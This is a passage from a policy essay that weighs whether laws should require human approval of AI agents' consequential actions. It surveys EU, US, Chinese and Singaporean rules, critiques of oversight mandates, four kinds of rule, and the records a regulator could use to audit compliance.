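In the EU, software that informs treatment decisions usually counts as a medical device that needs outside certification, so a European version of Doctronic would probably be high-risk. The furniture maker's agent wouldn't be high-risk, whether it paid €48 or €48,000, because the Act classifies systems by intended use. A listed system can also fall outside the high-risk category if it does only narrow or preparatory work, such as sorting loan documents, and doesn't profile people.

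Article 14 doesn't apply yet, even to high-risk systems. An amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The change took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which does apply, restricts decisions about people that software makes entirely by itself, such as refusing a loan. It allows them in some cases, for example when the person explicitly consents, but that person can then ask for a human to intervene. The intervention can come after the decision, so this isn't a preview either. The proposed Digital Fairness Act wouldn't guarantee previews, since consumers could choose to confirm almost nothing.

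### American laws and bills

California's privacy regulations cover automated decisions about matters such as lending, employment and healthcare, and businesses must comply with the main duties from January 2027. They count a person as involved in a decision only if she knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. This is a good definition of a real review, but the regulations don't require one for every decision. Businesses can instead notify people and, in many cases, let them opt out.

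Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, let people appeal some harmful automated decisions and required the appeal to, "if technically feasible, allow for human review". The legislature postponed the act before it could take effect. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over defective AI products. It hasn't become law and wouldn't require anyone to approve an agent's actions. State legislatures consider hundreds of AI bills a year, so one of those bills may contain a narrower duty.

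### China's guidelines and Singapore's checkpoints

China has come closest to stating a general principle. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies issued a policy on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates in full. The policy calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only users may make, decisions that need their authorisation, and decisions that agents may make alone. It also calls for users to keep "the ultimate decision-making authority over autonomous agent actions".

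The policy doesn't specify which decisions belong in each group, so a firm can't tell from it whether a €4,800 transfer has to wait. "Ultimate" authority could also mean a right to cancel afterwards, which is no use if the money has gone. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes the policy as rules that place requirements on developers, but Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it guidelines, and most of the text sets out work for authorities and industry. For sensitive sectors, the policy directs regulators to decide where agents may operate and to use measures such as filing requirements, testing and recalls.

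Binding rules may follow in China, which has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to Outlook India. The country's plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for specific rules on agents, though Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* (2026) notes that the plan doesn't yet specify how an agent would prove its authority to act for someone. A draft security guide on how agents interact was open for comment until 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026).

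In the meantime, Chinese industry bodies have adopted their own codes. The payment industry's association released one in August under the central bank's guidance. Yicai Global's *China’s Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that members must set clear limits on an agent's authority, verify what the user intends to pay for, and use safeguards such as transaction limits. 李 (2026), in *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》*, writes that members should notify the association and have a fallback ready before an agent starts payments on its own initiative. A signed set of limits might be enough to verify a user's intentions without showing her each payment.

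In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba launched a broader pact under which users keep final control over "important matters", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). Like the May policy, the pact as reported does not specify which matters are important.

Singapore's January 2026 framework is more specific, though it binds nobody. IMDA suggests that organisations require a person's approval for:

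- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create liability
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

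The third item is a useful addition to the usual triggers because it can catch errors that nobody listed. The list works well as guidance because a firm can leave out what doesn't suit it. If the list were law, its second item would require the bookkeeper to preview all 400 of the furniture maker's monthly invoices and every thank-you email.

### What a general duty could add

One argument for a mandate is that a legal minimum would stop companies from competing by removing confirmation steps. Suppose one payment company asks its customers to confirm large transfers and a rival advertises that it never interrupts them. The rival's product is faster, and customers may not notice the added risk until money goes missing.

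Buyers would also struggle to compare agents on this point today. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reports an audit of 63 public research papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described how the agent used its tools, and 37 clearly described how the system recorded its actions. Only 6 were clear about where the agent stopped for a check, 2 about how to recover from a mistake, and 1 about how anyone could challenge an action. The sample wasn't representative, and companies may have checks that they don't describe publicly. The audit is better support for making companies disclose their gates than for making them all add more.

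A mandate could also produce evidence of consent. If the law required a preview of the exact action, a company couldn't cite a vague permission from last year as proof that its customer agreed to a €4,800 transfer. The mandate would also identify someone who had to answer for the decision, much as the SRA requires named solicitors at Garfield to answer for the firm's work.

These benefits go mainly to the person who approves the action. The joiner would gain from the extra £600 that her agent wrongly added to the claim, so her approval does little to protect the café. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the people an action affects may need to know who authorised it and how to get it corrected. A preview for the user doesn't give those people either piece of information.

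### Reviewers who can't do the job

The best-known criticism of oversight mandates is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee software in government decisions. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty software look acceptable without making it safer.

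Reviewers' low detection rates in the experiments support the first part of Green's argument. But by the earlier cost rule, a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, can still be worth paying for when each transfer is $50,000. Green also studied software that helps officials judge other people's cases, whereas the joiner is checking a claim about her own unpaid bill and knows whether the café paid.

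His second point is harder to answer. Suppose a firm would accept an agent with a 1% error rate if no one reviewed its payments, but accepts one with a 1.2% error rate because the law requires a person to approve each payment. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of the errors, about 1.04% of payments still go wrong. The firm has paid for the reviews, and slightly more payments go wrong than would have without them.

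Green would require an agency to justify using the software at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. This test seems about right for a state that plans to let software renew prescriptions. It would be demanding for a small firm buying software to pay invoices, although the supplier could provide much of the evidence.

Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned about what happens to the reviewer after an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the system and its makers, even when the people blamed had little control over it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228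 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely done, and stalled the plane. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish argues that the automation had also left them badly prepared.

A bookkeeper who has ten seconds to approve each payment could end up in the same position, because her name would be on approvals that her employer gave her no time to check.

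Removing the approval step would only shift the blame, though, perhaps to a customer who authorised her agent in general terms and never saw the purchase. Sometimes the reviewer also deserves blame. The lawyers in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, for example, could have checked their citations. A fair law would hold a reviewer responsible only if she had enough time and information to check the action and could refuse it without being punished. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the training, authority and support they need.

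### Delay and lost access

A mandate would also make some services too expensive. If a doctor earns $120 an hour and spends two minutes on each renewal, her time costs $4, as much as Doctronic charged for a renewal when its pilot began. The company would have to raise its price or hurry the doctor, and some patients might go without their drugs while they wait for an appointment. Anyone counting the errors a mandate prevents should also count these patients.

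GFMA, the financial industry group, asked the FSB to avoid language that could seem to require human oversight in all circumstances. It argues that for lower-risk uses, automated controls and independent testing may work better than manual steps that add nothing. The industry has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but Anthropic's experiment supports its argument. The automated reviewer's detection rate was 89%, compared with 13.6% for the human testers, yet only the testers' review would satisfy a law that required a person.

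Shi and DiFranzo also reject constant approval. They would put checks before consequential actions that are hard to reverse, involve high uncertainty, or affect people other than the user. This is sensible, but a legislature would still have to turn it into a rule that firms could follow and regulators could enforce.

### Four kinds of rule

There are at least four ways to write such a law:

- A fixed list would require a person to approve, say, every payment above €1,000, every prescription and every court filing.
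- A risk-based duty would have each firm work out which of its agent's actions are high-risk and hold those for approval.
- A performance standard would require whoever reviews the actions, whether a person or software, to catch a minimum share of planted errors.
- Liability for outcomes would leave the design to the firm but make it pay for the harm its agent causes.

Three errors show where they differ. In the first, the furniture maker's agent pays €900 to an account that a fraudster supplied by email. In the second, software renews the apixaban prescription at 5 mg, although the patient's latest blood test means she probably needs half that dose. In the third, the joiner's agent changes her claim to £6,800 after she approved it at £6,200.

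| Rule | €900 to the fraudster | Apixaban at the old dose | The changed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Goes through, because it is under €1,000 | Waits for a doctor, who may not see the blood test | Waits, if the approval has to cover the final version |
| Risk-based duty | Waits, if the firm treats new accounts as risky | Waits, if the company treats blood thinners as risky | May go through as a routine small claim |
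| Performance standard | A tested check would probably catch it | A tested check might catch it, if the blood test is available | Hard to apply, because most people file too few claims |
| Liability | The agent's provider may have to repay €900 | The patient may get compensation if she is harmed and can prove why | The café may recover its costs after disputing the figure |

A fixed list of actions that require previews is the easiest rule to follow and enforce. It suits acts that are few, serious and easy to define, such as filing a claim or accepting a settlement. It works badly for payments, where a fraudster can keep each payment just below the limit. It also needs an exception for emergencies, like the one in China's draft rules for delivery riders and other platform workers. According to City News Service's *China Drafts Rules to Rein in Algorithms That Manage Gig Workers*, a person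 should in principle make major decisions such as banning a worker's account, but if an algorithm has to act in an emergency, a person should promptly review what it did. Reviewing the action afterward works for an account ban, which the platform can lift, but would be much less useful for a drug the patient has already taken.

A risk-based duty can cover the €900 payment that the list misses. But it lets the firm decide which actions are risky, and the firm saves money by sending fewer of them for approval. A regulator may also find it hard to prove that the firm's judgement was unreasonable. Publishing a few compulsory triggers, such as any change to a supplier's bank details, would help.

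The performance standard is the only one of the four that directly tests whether the check works. It suits payments best, because a firm makes many of them and can plant errors with a known right answer. Renewals are harder to test this way, since competent doctors sometimes disagree about them. The standard also requires a fair number of tests. If the law required reviewers to catch half of all planted errors, a bookkeeper would have to catch at least 26 of 40 before a regulator could be reasonably confident that she met the standard, because someone who catches only half in the long run would score that high about 4% of the time. For small firms, the regulator could instead require the agent's supplier to test its review screen with staff from many customers.

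Liability gives firms a reason to find the cheapest check that works, which may be comparing account numbers rather than showing a preview. California already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But compensation comes after the harm, and a patient with a serious bleed may not be able to prove that the dose caused it. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, would help her claim for the injury, but they don't compensate purely financial losses such as the furniture maker's €900.

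A workable law would probably combine these approaches. A short fixed list could cover court filings, settlements and new prescriptions, which the law generally already requires a person to decide. A performance standard could cover payments and routine renewals, and liability could apply to both groups. This would be much narrower than a duty to preview every high-stakes action, and regulators would have to build the testing system first.

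### Records a regulator could check

Whatever the rule, a regulator needs more than a log entry that says "approved". The following records would let it test whether a firm complied:

| What the firm records | What a regulator could find |
|---|---|
| The proposed action, the preview and the action carried out | Changes made after approval |
| The approval rule in force, and why the action did or didn't wait | Actions that should have gone to a reviewer |
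| The reviewer's name, role and authority | Approvals by someone who had no right to give them |
| When the preview appeared and when the reviewer decided | Two-second approvals and missed deadlines |
| Results of planted errors and random audits | The share of errors that reviewers catch |
| Complaints, reversals and corrections | Harm that got past the review |

The regulator should also compare the log with records the firm doesn't control. If the log shows 4,980 payments and the bank statement shows 5,000, either 20 payments bypassed the gate or the log is incomplete. Pharmacy records and court dockets could serve the same purpose for prescriptions and filings.

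In its May 2026 update, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. These figures are easy to collect and useful for choosing whom to audit, though they can't replace a measured detection rate. IMDA also suggests that firms could require a written reason before a reviewer approves or rejects a high-risk action. This might make reviewers think more carefully, but if they have to do it 50 times a day, they will probably give the regulator the same stock reason each time.

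The records also have to be comparable. GFMA notes that large AI providers often use their own formats for audit logs and safety controls, so a bank with three providers may need three separate monitoring systems. A regulator could fix this by specifying a common format for a few fields. Each action should have one identifier that appears in every version of the record, as Shi and DiFranzo recommend. An auditor could then see the full history, while the café would get only the part that concerns it, the name of the organisation responsible and a way to dispute the claim.

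Keeping every preview in full would be risky because previews may contain medical histories or confidential legal advice. For routine checks, a regulator could often work with the fingerprints, times and decisions, and ask for the contents only when something looks wrong. The firm would still need to keep the contents long enough for disputes. Under the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must generally keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but EU payment law gives customers up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. A firm that deleted its records after six months might be unable to show what the customer approved.
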